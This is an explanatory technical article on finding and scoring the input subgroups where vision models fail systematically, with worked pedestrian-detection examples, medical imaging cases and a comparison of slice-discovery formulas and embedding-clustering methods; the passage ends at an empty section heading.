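# Finding and visualising the subgroups of inputs on which deep learning models fail, and what this proves about safety

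## Systematic weaknesses and why average accuracy hides them

Engineers usually judge a deep neural network by its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies or otherwise answers correctly in a test set, which is a collection of examples with known answers kept out of training. Because accuracy is an average, a network can score well overall and still fail often on one recognisable kind of input, such as pedestrians in dark clothing.

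Inputs that share a describable property form a subgroup. A weak subgroup is one on which the network does clearly worse than on the whole test set. If the failure recurs on new inputs with that property, it is a systematic weakness. The literature also uses the terms "slice", "stratum" and "blindspot", and *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) uses "slice" and "subgroup" interchangeably. The model under test is the network being examined for failures.

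### Counting errors one object at a time

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so its errors are easy to count. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, each with a confidence score, and it may find only some of the twenty pedestrians in a street scene. Researchers therefore check each pedestrian separately using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Identical boxes score 1. A box of the right size that is a third of its width too far to one side scores 0.5, a common threshold for counting the pedestrian as detected.

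*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in European street scenes. A pedestrian counts as missed if no predicted box overlaps theirs with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, and a subgroup's miss rate is the share of its pedestrians that the detector misses. The rate also depends on the minimum confidence a box needs to count. Cascade R-CNN, one of the eight, missed 1.2% of pedestrians when every box counted and 10.8% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 did.

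False alarms are harder to sort into subgroups, because when a detector mistakes a lamp post for a person, there is no posture or clothing to record. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) leave false alarms out of *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* because a description of everything a detector might mistake for a person would have to cover most of what can appear in a street.

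### An invented example: 10,000 pedestrians

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and a detector misses 500 of them. These made-up numbers illustrate how an average can hide a weakness. The performance gap in the table is accuracy on the whole test set minus accuracy on the subgroup.

| Group | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Performance gap | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
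| Whole test set | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | – | 100% |
| A: partly occluded | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 5 points | 40% |
| B: partly occluded, in dark clothing (all inside A) | 400 | 80 | 20% | 15 points | 16% |
| C: wheelchair users (none of them in A) | 40 | 20 | 50% | 45 points | 4% |

The overall miss rate is a weighted sum. If a subgroup makes up a share *w* of the test set, then

$$\text{overall rate} = w \times \text{subgroup rate} + (1-w) \times \text{rate on everyone else}.$$

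For the wheelchair users, *w* is 0.004. The overall rate would be 4.8% if the detector found all of them and 5.2% if it missed them all. A reader who saw only the overall rate could not confidently tell these two detectors apart.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. Gannamaneni and colleagues examined a Faster R-CNN, a widely used type of detector, on driving images from the BDD100k dataset, excluding very small pedestrians. Its overall error rate was about 5.7%, but they estimated a rate of 22% in one subgroup containing 14% of the pedestrians. In two of their three driving and rail models, occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour appeared repeatedly among the properties that defined the weak subgroups.

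### Two early findings

In *Gender Shades*, an influential demonstration of systematic weaknesses, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist confirmed the skin types.

| Product | Overall error | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
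|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ failed only on darker-skinned women and did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so analysing the results by skin type alone would not have located the failure. To check whether poor photographs explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African pictures, which had the most consistent pose and lighting. All of Microsoft's errors on those pictures involved darker-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that skin itself was the cause, since darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

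A product's overall error rate depends on the mix of people in the benchmark as well as on the product. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately balanced theirs. In IJB-A, a US government face benchmark of the time, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If IBM's four subgroup error rates had carried over to that mix, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

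People think to record skin type and sex, but a model can also fail on subgroups that nobody has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification. A diagnostic label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions, and if the data do not distinguish them, a network can fail on one without any reported figure showing it.

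Their most troubling case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray network and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. Drains treat the condition, so patients who have one have already been diagnosed. The team then labelled the test images for drains and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated and hid the network's weaker performance on untreated patients, who are at greater risk of dying.

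In a second case, with much smaller numbers, a hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed about 12 fractures, 4 of them subtle, so subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but a third of the misses. The difference was statistically significant, though four missed fractures are too few to give a precise percentage.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups, all of which are still used in current methods. They labelled every subtype in advance, had an expert look for patterns among the errors, and used an algorithm to cluster the images. Simple clustering worked on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one. It barely separated the subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

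Hospitals still often run imaging models without records of age, device or image quality, so auditors cannot form the groups they need to check (Li, Li and colleagues, *Beyond Metadata*, 2026). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that even complete patient records miss some causes of failure, because these lie in the image signal and clinical logs do not record them.

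### Where the properties come from

Godfrey and colleagues illustrate subgroup testing with a table of 16 loan applicants. The model is right about 13 of them (81%), including all seven women but only six of the nine men. Sorting the table reveals the weak group because the columns list each applicant's properties, but photographs don't come with such columns.

Metadata are labels that describe an input beyond the answer the network has to give, such as the lighting, the person's age, or how much of the body a parked car covers. A semantic dimension is one such property with its possible values, for instance clothing colour with the values "dark" and "bright". In driving and rail, many of the dimensions worth recording can come from the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. An ODD might specify city streets, daylight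 and dusk, dry or wet roads, and the kinds of people to expect there. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which accompanies United Nations rules on automated driving systems, also covers ODDs.

Labelling every pedestrian by hand is expensive, so many methods use embeddings instead. A network converts an image's pixels into successive lists of numbers, and methods often use the list just before the final answer as the embedding. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists, so they lie close together if one treats the numbers as coordinates. Closeness can therefore stand in for a shared property, but it reflects the similarities the network learned, which may not match anything a person would name.

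CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, places images and texts in one embedding space, with a picture near the sentences that describe it. This lets a program label images without further training. To decide whether a pedestrian wears dark clothing, the program compares the image's embedding with those of "a person in dark clothes" and "a person in bright clothes" and picks the nearer. CLIP can also propose descriptions. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a method that finds a cluster of errors and then looks up the text closest to it. CLIP's labels can be wrong. In samples that Gannamaneni and colleagues checked by hand, the "dark clothing" label was right for 76% of the pedestrians given that label in BDD100k and 65% in Cityscapes, another driving dataset.

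### High error and coherence

A subgroup counts as weak only if its error rate is high and its members share one property that a person can name. The subgroup's coherence is the degree to which its members share that property.

A high error rate alone does not make a group useful. In the invented example, the 500 missed pedestrians form a group with a 100% miss rate, but this group gives no hint about which pedestrians the detector will miss tomorrow or what data to collect. Selecting only the errors can also distort a real weakness. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a search returns only the other 10%, the group is easy to name, as zebras with people, and the classifier seems to be wrong on all such pictures.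 In the pedestrian example, a search that returned only the 80 missed members of subgroup B would make the subgroup's miss rate appear to be 100% instead of 20%.

A coherent subgroup must also have a higher error rate than average to count as a systematic weakness. "Pedestrians carrying umbrellas" is easy to name and photograph, but if the detector misses 5% of them, the same share as for all pedestrians, it has no particular weakness on that subgroup to fix.

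What counts as "clearly worse" is a convention. Plumb and colleagues compare a subgroup with the rest of the data, while Gannamaneni and colleagues compare it with the whole test set, including the subgroup. For the occluded pedestrians in A, this reduces the gap from 6.25 points to 5, because A is large enough for its own errors to raise the test-set average noticeably. In most of their experiments, Gannamaneni and colleagues required an error rate at least 1.5 times the average. That threshold is 7.5% in the example, and A, B and C all meet it. Without its darkly dressed pedestrians, however, A only just meets it, as the detector misses 120 of the remaining 1,600, exactly 7.5%. Occlusion still matters without dark clothing, but much of A's weakness comes from B.

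### Failures of other kinds

A pedestrian detector that misses one man at a bus stop but finds the next thousand people like him has made an isolated error. A systematic weakness can be tested, because the failure should recur when the same conditions are staged again. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American car-testing body, ran track tests of this kind on three 2023 car models for *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Researchers drove each car at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing in the dark. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at any of three levels of street lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run of the study. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night-time evaluation, which uses dummies dressed in black shirts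 and blue trousers.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a network fail, often with changes too faint for a person to notice. A systematic weakness can cause failures on ordinary inputs without an attacker, as when a network fails to detect a wheelchair user crossing the road because it performs poorly on wheelchair users in general.

Inputs from outside the ODD are a separate problem. If a detector's ODD is dry city streets and it fails on a snowbound mountain pass, the remedy is to keep the car off the pass. Wheelchair users are to be expected on city streets, so missing them is a weakness within the ODD even if none appeared in the training data. Software that flags statistically unusual inputs cannot determine whether an image is outside the ODD, because it compares the image with past data and not with the written ODD. Li and colleagues note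 that such software can also miss a harmful change in how common a subgroup is, because each image on its own looks ordinary.

Fairness disparities are weak subgroups defined by a property, such as age, sex or skin colour, that should not affect how well a system protects someone. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they performed markedly worse on children. Performance was balanced overall between light and dark skin, but differed significantly between the sexes at night. Reflective strips and glare also produce weak subgroups, though these do not involve discrimination. Khoshkdahan and colleagues apply a fairness measure to body posture and report that detectors more often miss people who stand with their legs parallel or appear side-on. Missing people who appear side-on is the more dangerous failure, because drivers typically see someone crossing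 the road from that angle.

### Two meanings of "component"

Engineers usually use "safety-relevant component" to mean a function of the vehicle, such as pedestrian detection. If pedestrian detection fails, the car may not brake. The IIHS tests measured whole pedestrian-braking systems from the outside, and they could not show why the Honda and the Mazda performed poorly.

In research on the insides of networks, a component is a part of the network itself, such as a group of artificial neurons or an intermediate result, that causes the wrong answers. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) study networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a picture of a mole, and then derive the diagnosis from those concepts alone. They can trace a group of errors to the concepts that cause it by overwriting one concept and checking whether the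 diagnosis changes.

The miss rate of subgroup B measures how well the detector performs as one function of the vehicle. Whether a miss leads to a collision also depends on radar, tracking over time and the brakes. We also cannot tell from the 80 misses which part of the network caused them.

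## How weak subgroups are scored and ranked

A search over recorded properties produces far more subgroups than anyone can inspect. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) evaluated 12,021 combinations of two properties and 27,288 of three on US census data with 68 columns. Engineers read only the top of the ranked list, so the ranking formula largely determines which weaknesses they learn about.

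These formulas, called discrepancy measures, score how far performance on a subgroup departs from a reference, or how far two models disagree on an input. The choice of formula can change which subgroup ranks first. In the invented pedestrian test set from the previous section, the detector misses 5% of 10,000 pedestrians. Group A is the 2,000 who are partly occluded (10% missed), B is the 400 people in A who also wear dark clothing (20% missed), and C is the 40 wheelchair users (50% missed). Each group ranks first under at least one commonly used formula.

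Below, $e_S$ is the error rate on a subgroup $S$, and $e$ is the error rate on the whole test set. The subgroup contains $n_S$ inputs and the test set contains $n$.

### Gaps, ratios and effect sizes

The simplest score is the performance gap, $e_S - e$. It is 5 points for A, 15 for B and 45 for C. DivExplorer, the tool that Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis describe in *Looking for Trouble*, ranks subgroups by the same subtraction, under the name divergence:

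$$\Delta_f(S) = f(S) - f(D)$$

Here $D$ is the whole dataset and $f$ is any rate the user chooses. If $f$ is the miss rate, divergence equals the gap.

The choice of $f$ can change the ranking. Pastor and colleagues applied DivExplorer to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS had rated 8.8% of the people who did not reoffend as high risk. Of those who were African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, it had rated 30.8% as high risk. This divergence of 22 points was the largest they found. When they ranked by overall error rate instead, the top three groups were all made up of people under 25.

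Ranking by gap also tends to favour small groups. A subgroup's error rate is the weighted average of the rates in its parts, so however it is split, at least one part differs from the overall rate by at least as much as the whole subgroup does. For example, splitting A by clothing produces B, which has twice A's miss rate. At the extreme, a single missed pedestrian is a subgroup with a gap of 95 points. DivExplorer therefore ignores groups below a minimum share of the data. With the 10% minimum that Pastor and colleagues used for their main COMPAS results, only A would remain. With a 1% minimum, C would be excluded and B would rank first.

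The error ratio, $e_S / e$, is 2 for A, 4 for B and 10 for C. It ranks subgroups in the same order as the gap, because $e$ is the same for every subgroup, and it is mainly useful for setting a cut-off. Gannamaneni and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.5, which works only when the average error is fairly low. If a model is wrong on 70% of inputs, a subgroup would need an impossible error rate of 105% to reach that cut-off. For their rail model, which had a high average error, they lowered the cut-off to 1.0.

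SliceFinder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, measures the gap in units of spread. Its effect size is

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi_S - \psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

where $S'$ is everything outside the subgroup, $\psi$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the individual losses. The loss is a penalty for each input. It can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or it can be the log loss, which also grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. An effect size of 1 means that the two groups differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large and 1.3 very large. With losses of 0 and 1, A scores 0.25, B 0.49 and C 1.17.

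The ranking of two subgroups can reverse when each is compared with the rest of the data instead of the whole dataset. Chung and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average log loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 on men and 0.45 on people in professional occupations, so professionals were further above the overall average. But men had the larger effect size, which compares a subgroup with everyone outside it, at 0.28 against 0.18 for professionals. Men made up 20,000 of the 30,000 people and were compared with women, on whom the average loss was only 0.22.

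SliceFinder lists the subgroups that meet a minimum effect size set by the user and pass a test of statistical significance. It puts those with the fewest properties first, then the largest, then those with the greatest effect. It also drops any subgroup for which a shorter description already passes. At a minimum of 0.2, the list would contain A and then C, but not B, because "partly occluded" passes on its own. At a minimum of 0.4, A would fail, C would come first, and B would reappear provided "dark clothing" alone did not pass. Sagadeeva and Boehm object that dropping subgroups this way can hide those with the largest errors. At 0.2 it hides B, which has twice A's miss rate.

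DivExplorer's users can sort by statistical significance instead, using

$$t = \frac{|\mu_S - \mu_D|}{\sqrt{\nu_S + \nu_D}}$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate after adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer, and $\nu$ is the variance of that estimate, which shrinks as the group grows. The values are 7.1 for A, 7.5 for B and 5.9 for C. A high $t$ is strong evidence that a gap exists, but the gap itself may be small. C comes last because 40 people are few, although its miss rate is by far the worst.

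### Scores that count how many inputs are affected

Data-mining researchers worked on a similar problem before deep learning, under the name subgroup discovery: finding describable parts of a dataset in which some quantity is unusual. The review *Subgroup Discovery* notes that the field leaves users free to define what makes a subgroup interesting. One widely used definition is weighted relative accuracy, which multiplies the gap by the subgroup's share of the data:

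$$\text{WRAcc}(S) = \frac{n_S}{n}\,(e_S - e)$$

A now ranks first with 0.010, followed by B with 0.006 and C with 0.0018. Multiplying these values by 10,000 shows that the detector misses 100 more people in A than it would at its average rate, 60 more in B and 18 more in C.

Multiplying the gap by the share raised to a power $a$ gives a range of scores, from the gap itself at $a = 0$ to weighted relative accuracy at $a = 1$. C ranks first when $a$ is below 0.48, B when it is between 0.48 and 0.68, and A when it is higher. The right value of $a$ depends on how much the user cares about the number of people affected compared with the risk to each of them, and the detector's errors do not determine it.

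Another way to account for size is to multiply a subgroup's error rate by its number of errors, which gives 20 for A, 16 for B and 10 for C. But this score has no reference point, and the whole test set gets 0.05 × 500 = 25, higher than all three. The score can rank subgroups that have already passed a cut-off, but it cannot show that any of them is weak.

SliceLine subtracts a penalty for small size:

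$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{e_S}{e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{n_S} - 1\right)$$

The first bracket is the error ratio minus 1. The second grows as the subgroup shrinks, from 4 for A to 24 for B and 249 for C. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The whole test set scores 0, and SliceLine reports only subgroups that score above 0. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the value used in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, B scores highest at 1.65, followed by A at 0.75 and C at −3.9.

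Chung and colleagues had considered a weighted sum of this kind and rejected it, because "it is not clear how size relates to loss" and users would struggle to set the weight. The example supports their objection, since A ranks first at any weight below 0.91, B between 0.91 and 0.97, and C above 0.97. On four real datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm likewise found that the top subgroup shrank as they raised the weight. *Slicefinder*, a Python version of SliceLine, has a default weight of 0.6, according to its documentation. At that weight A, B and C all score below zero, so under the paper's rule a user who kept it would see none of them.

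SliceLine also has a minimum subgroup size, by default 32 inputs or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. In the example, the minimum is 100 pedestrians, so the tool would discard C before scoring it, whatever the weight. Gannamaneni and colleagues kept the 1% minimum in their driving and rail experiments, so a group as rare as C could not have appeared in their results.

| Score | A: partly occluded | B: occluded, dark clothing | C: wheelchair users | First |
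|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap, or divergence of the miss rate | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | C |
| Error ratio | 2 | 4 | 10 | C |
| SliceFinder's effect size | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.17 | C |
| DivExplorer's $t$ | 7.1 | 7.5 | 5.9 | B |
| SliceLine, weight 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.65 | −3.9 | B |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.0018 | A |
| Error rate × number of errors | 20 | 16 | 10 | A |

Some measures with similar names score a whole model. In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022) recorded the background colour of 20,000 test images and computed the standard deviation of accuracy across the colours, weighting each colour by its number of images. Their MacroStd computes this deviation within each class, such as "bird" or "airplane", and combines the classes with equal weight. If we divide the pedestrians into B, the rest of A, C and everyone else, the weighted standard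 deviation is about 4.5 points. An engineer could use that figure to tell which of two detectors performs more evenly across the groups, but not which group needs attention.

### Disagreement between models

All the scores above require a label, meaning the right answer, for every input. We can compare two models without labels, which helps when labels are expensive. Semantic segmentation, for instance, assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "road" or "person", and outlining an object can take an annotator ten times as long as drawing a box around it.

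Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, start from a very large pool $U$ of unlabelled images and pick those on which two segmentation models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, differ most:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in U} \; d\big(f_1(x), f_2(x)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. Extra conditions keep the chosen images varied. People then label only those images, and the researchers compare both models' outputs with the labels. They repeated this for every pair among ten models and ranked a model higher if the others exposed fewer of its failures.

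The method chooses images on which the two models disagree, so at most one model can be right about each image. If the image's label shows that one model is right, the result counts in that model's favour. If both are wrong, for example when one labels a cow as a horse and the other labels it as a dog, the image exposes a failure of each but does little to show which is better. When a task has only two possible answers, such as whether a pedestrian is present, every disagreement reveals exactly one error.

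Comparing two models' outputs does not reveal errors that both make. If both overlook the same person, their outputs match and the image never reaches a human. Suppose a second pedestrian detector misses 15 of the 20 wheelchair users that the first one misses, and finds the other 25 in the group. The detectors disagree about only 5 of the 40, although the first misses half of them and the second more than a third. Detectors trained on the same images, few of which show wheelchair users, could easily share a weakness like this, so agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right.

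The competition also selects single images and not subgroups. Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018), in *Controversy Rules*, rank describable subgroups by the average disagreement among several classifiers:

$$\varphi(S) = \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i \in S} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_c p_{ic}\log_2 p_{ic}$$

Here, $p_{ic}$ is the share of classifiers that give input $i$ the label $c$, and $H_i$ is the entropy of the votes. With ten classifiers and two labels, $H_i$ is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 0 for a unanimous vote.

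Where the true label is available, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues add it as one more vote, so that a unanimous error no longer scores zero. But a unanimous error can still rank below a split vote. With five classifiers, the entropy is 0.65 if all are wrong and 0.92 if three are right and two wrong. Their second variant adds as many copies of the true label as there are classifiers, which raises the unanimous error to 1 and lowers the split vote to 0.72. This corrects the ranking but requires labelling every input, which the comparison between models was meant to avoid.

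If the inputs are labelled, one can also subtract one model's loss from another's on each input and rank subgroups by the difference. Godfrey and colleagues call a score of this kind "expertise". Chung and colleagues suggest this comparison for deciding whether a new version of a model is safe to release, since a version that is better on average may be worse for some groups.

### Do the members belong together?

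A weak subgroup must also be coherent. The most direct way to ensure this is to define membership by an explicit rule over the metadata, such as "occlusion above 90% and male", as Gannamaneni and colleagues do. The rule then serves as the subgroup's name. Long rules are harder to act on, so SliceFinder ranks subgroups defined by fewer properties first.

Without metadata, researchers usually measure how close a subgroup's members are in an embedding space. One measure is the average cosine similarity between the members' embeddings and their centre. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Another measure is the variance of the embeddings, which is low for a tight group. Both rely on straight-line directions and distances being meaningful throughout the space.

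Yu, Zou and colleagues question this in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Real images tend to lie on a curved surface within the space, a manifold, and two points on neighbouring folds can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Yu and colleagues approximate the surface by linking each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and define

$$\text{compactness}(S) = \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

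where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The result is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the subgroup. Large groups have an advantage, since the whole dataset contains everyone's neighbours and so scores $k$, the maximum. When Yu and colleagues compare tools, they therefore take the same number of images from each.

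The measure was tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with hand-labelled attributes. The test compared the whole dataset with groups of images sharing one attribute (blond hair or not, male or not) and groups sharing both. Compactness rose each time the group was narrowed, which implies some correction for size, because otherwise the whole dataset would have the highest compactness. Variance should have fallen as the groups narrowed, but it sometimes rose.

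This test showed that groups people could name were compact. A search tool needs compact groups to be nameable, which does not follow from that result. Forty consecutive video frames of one cyclist would form a very compact group, but they might have only that street and that afternoon in common. Conversely, wheelchair users photographed in forty different cities share an obvious property but may be scattered across the embedding space.

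Gannamaneni and colleagues provide some evidence on the reverse direction. They compared the top group from each of three tools that work in embedding spaces (Domino, Spotlight and SVM FD) with the five worst subgroups found using CelebA's own labels. The overlap, which is the number of shared images divided by the number in either group, was between 0.11 and 0.32. When they looked at sample images, they struggled to tell what set any of the three groups apart. However, they did not compute manifold compactness for these groups, and low overlap could also mean that a tool had found a weakness that CelebA's labels don't cover. Compactness is best treated as a reason to look at a group, and the group's name still needs to be checked.

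CB-SLICE, the concept-based method of Konforti and colleagues, combines compactness with agreement on the wrong answer. For each group of errors it computes

$$\text{informativeness} = \left(1 - e^{-m/\tau}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(G + \frac{1+K}{2}\right), \qquad G = 1 - \frac{H}{\log L}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant and not the error rate. $G$ measures agreement. $H$ is the entropy of the wrong answers within the group and $L$ is the number of possible answers, so $G$ is 1 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 0 if its mistakes are spread evenly over all the answers. $K$ is the average cosine similarity to the group's centre, computed on the model's predictions for its named concepts. The factor in front penalises small groups: $m$ is the group's effective number of members, since an image can belong partly to several groups, and the user chooses $\tau$.

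Suppose a task has seven possible answers, and in one group the model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and a different wrong answer 10% of the time. $G$ is then 0.83. If $K$ is 0.8, the score is 0.55 when $m$ equals $\tau$ and 0.82 when $m$ equals $3\tau$.

The formula contains no error rate because CB-SLICE forms its groups only from errors. A high value therefore indicates a consistent kind of mistake, which helps with debugging, but finding out whether the mistake comes from a weak subgroup still requires counting the correct answers. For missed pedestrians, the agreement term would add no information, since every error is of the same kind.

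### Precision@10 grades the tool

Papers that propose search tools often report Precision@10, which does not rank subgroups at all. It measures how well a tool recovers subgroups that the researchers already know to be weak, often because they planted the weakness by making certain images rare in the training data. Konforti and colleagues, who credit it to the team behind Domino, compute it as

$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\max_j P_{10}(i,j)$$

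$T$ is the number of planted subgroups, and $P_{10}(i,j)$ is the share of the ten most typical members of found group $j$ that belong to planted subgroup $i$. If there are two planted subgroups, and the top ten members of their best-matching found groups include 9 from the first subgroup and 4 from the second, respectively, the tool scores $(0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65$.

Precision@10 covers only ten images from a group, and the rest can be very different. In one of Konforti and colleagues' tests, the planted subgroups were land birds photographed over water and water birds photographed over land. Domino reached a Precision@10 of 0.53 on an ordinary network, but on average only 5% of all the images in its matching groups belonged to the planted subgroups. An engineer who computed an error rate on such a group would mostly be measuring errors on images outside the planted subgroups.

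Yu and colleagues also object that Precision@10 gives a tool no credit for finding a real weakness that the benchmark's labels do not cover. They propose manifold compactness as a substitute that needs no planted subgroups. On a benchmark of 886 settings, the two measures ranked four tools in the same order for two of the three types of planted weakness. For the third, in which the training data contained a misleading correlation, Domino and Spotlight swapped places. Yu and colleagues' own tool came first throughout. Because it searches for compact groups directly, its lead on Precision@10 is better evidence of its quality than its lead on compactness.

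### Frequency and severity

In several of these scores, a larger subgroup counts as more important. Pastor and colleagues explicitly assume that a divergence is more consequential when it affects more of the dataset. This is true for average accuracy on that dataset. On the road, however, a subgroup's importance depends on how often the vehicle meets people in it, and test sets are rarely assembled to match that frequency.

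Suppose the vehicle's route passes a clinic, and wheelchair users make up 5% of the pedestrians there instead of 0.4%. If the miss rates within the groups stay the same, C's weighted relative accuracy rises from 0.0018 to about 0.021, and its SliceLine score rises from −3.9 to about 4.8. C moves from last to first on both scores, although the detector has not changed.

None of the formulas includes severity either. In those that use error rates, missing a man waiting well back on the pavement counts the same as missing a child stepping off the kerb in front of the car. Log loss has the same limitation, because it measures only how wrong the model's probabilities were. To rank groups by expected harm, engineers would have to multiply each miss rate by how often the vehicle meets that group and by how bad a miss would be. They would need traffic data to estimate the frequency and an analysis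 of the whole vehicle to estimate the severity.

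## Clustering errors in a network's learned representations

Scores such as weighted relative accuracy can only rank subgroups that someone has already defined. When a test set has no metadata for defining subgroups, researchers run the model being tested on labelled images, convert each image to an embedding, and look for regions of the embedding space where errors are common. A person or a captioning program then examines the images from each region and tries to name what they share.

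The images must come from outside the training set. A deep network usually fits its training images almost perfectly, so, as Yu and colleagues note, its mistakes on those images reveal little about how it will perform on new ones.

### Three design choices

Plumb and colleagues compare these methods by three design choices: which network produces the embedding, whether to reduce the embedding's dimensionality, and what shape a subgroup can have.

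The obvious source of embeddings is the last layer of the model under test. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives an argument for using it. A network computes its answer from that layer, so if it embeds collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain in the same way, it must do equally well on both. If it does worse on those without a drain, the two groups must be at least partly separate in the embeddings, and the larger the difference in accuracy, the more separate they must be.

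Partly separate groups may not form tidy clusters. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that learns to tell old faces from young ones but sees very few old women in training. It may memorise those few and embed old women in new photographs quite differently. Jain and colleagues therefore used CLIP, which was not trained on the task.

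In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) compared embeddings while keeping the clustering method fixed. On photographs with planted weak subgroups, CLIP's embedding scored nearly 15 points higher on Precision@10 than the classifier's own last layer. BiT, a large network trained on images alone, did as well as CLIP, so the advantage in this test came from using an outside network, not from CLIP's link to language. The advantage was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading correlation. A classifier that recognises water birds by the water behind them has to record water in its own embedding. The best embedding therefore depends on the cause of the weakness, which an engineer doesn't know before searching.

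Networks other than the one being tested also have gaps in what they represent. CLIP, for example, learned from web images, which include few X-rays. In tests on chest X-rays with simulated predictions, Eyuboglu and colleagues reached a Precision@10 of 0.77 using an embedding trained on medical images and text, compared with 0.70 using BiT.

An embedding often consists of hundreds of numbers, and clustering is usually easier with fewer. Some methods therefore compress the embedding first, for example with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. However, groups that are distinct in 512 dimensions can overlap when compressed to two.

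The shape of region a method looks for also limits what it can find. In *The Spotlight* (2021), d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues look for a ball-shaped region. Several other methods use Gaussian clusters, which are densest in the middle and may be stretched in some directions. Jain and colleagues draw a flat boundary through the space, and Yu and colleagues select any set of images that are close neighbours of one another.

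| Method | Embedding | Reduction | Shape of a subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE (2020) | Model under test | UMAP | Cluster within one class |
| Spotlight (2021) | Model under test | None | Ball |
| Domino (2022) | CLIP | To 128 dimensions | Gaussian cluster with typical labels and predictions |
| Failure directions (2022) | CLIP | None | One side of a flat boundary |
| PlaneSpot (2022) | Model under test | To 2 dimensions | Gaussian cluster on a map, with confidence added |
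| MCSD (2026) | CLIP | None | Any set of close neighbours |

### Clustering first and counting errors afterwards

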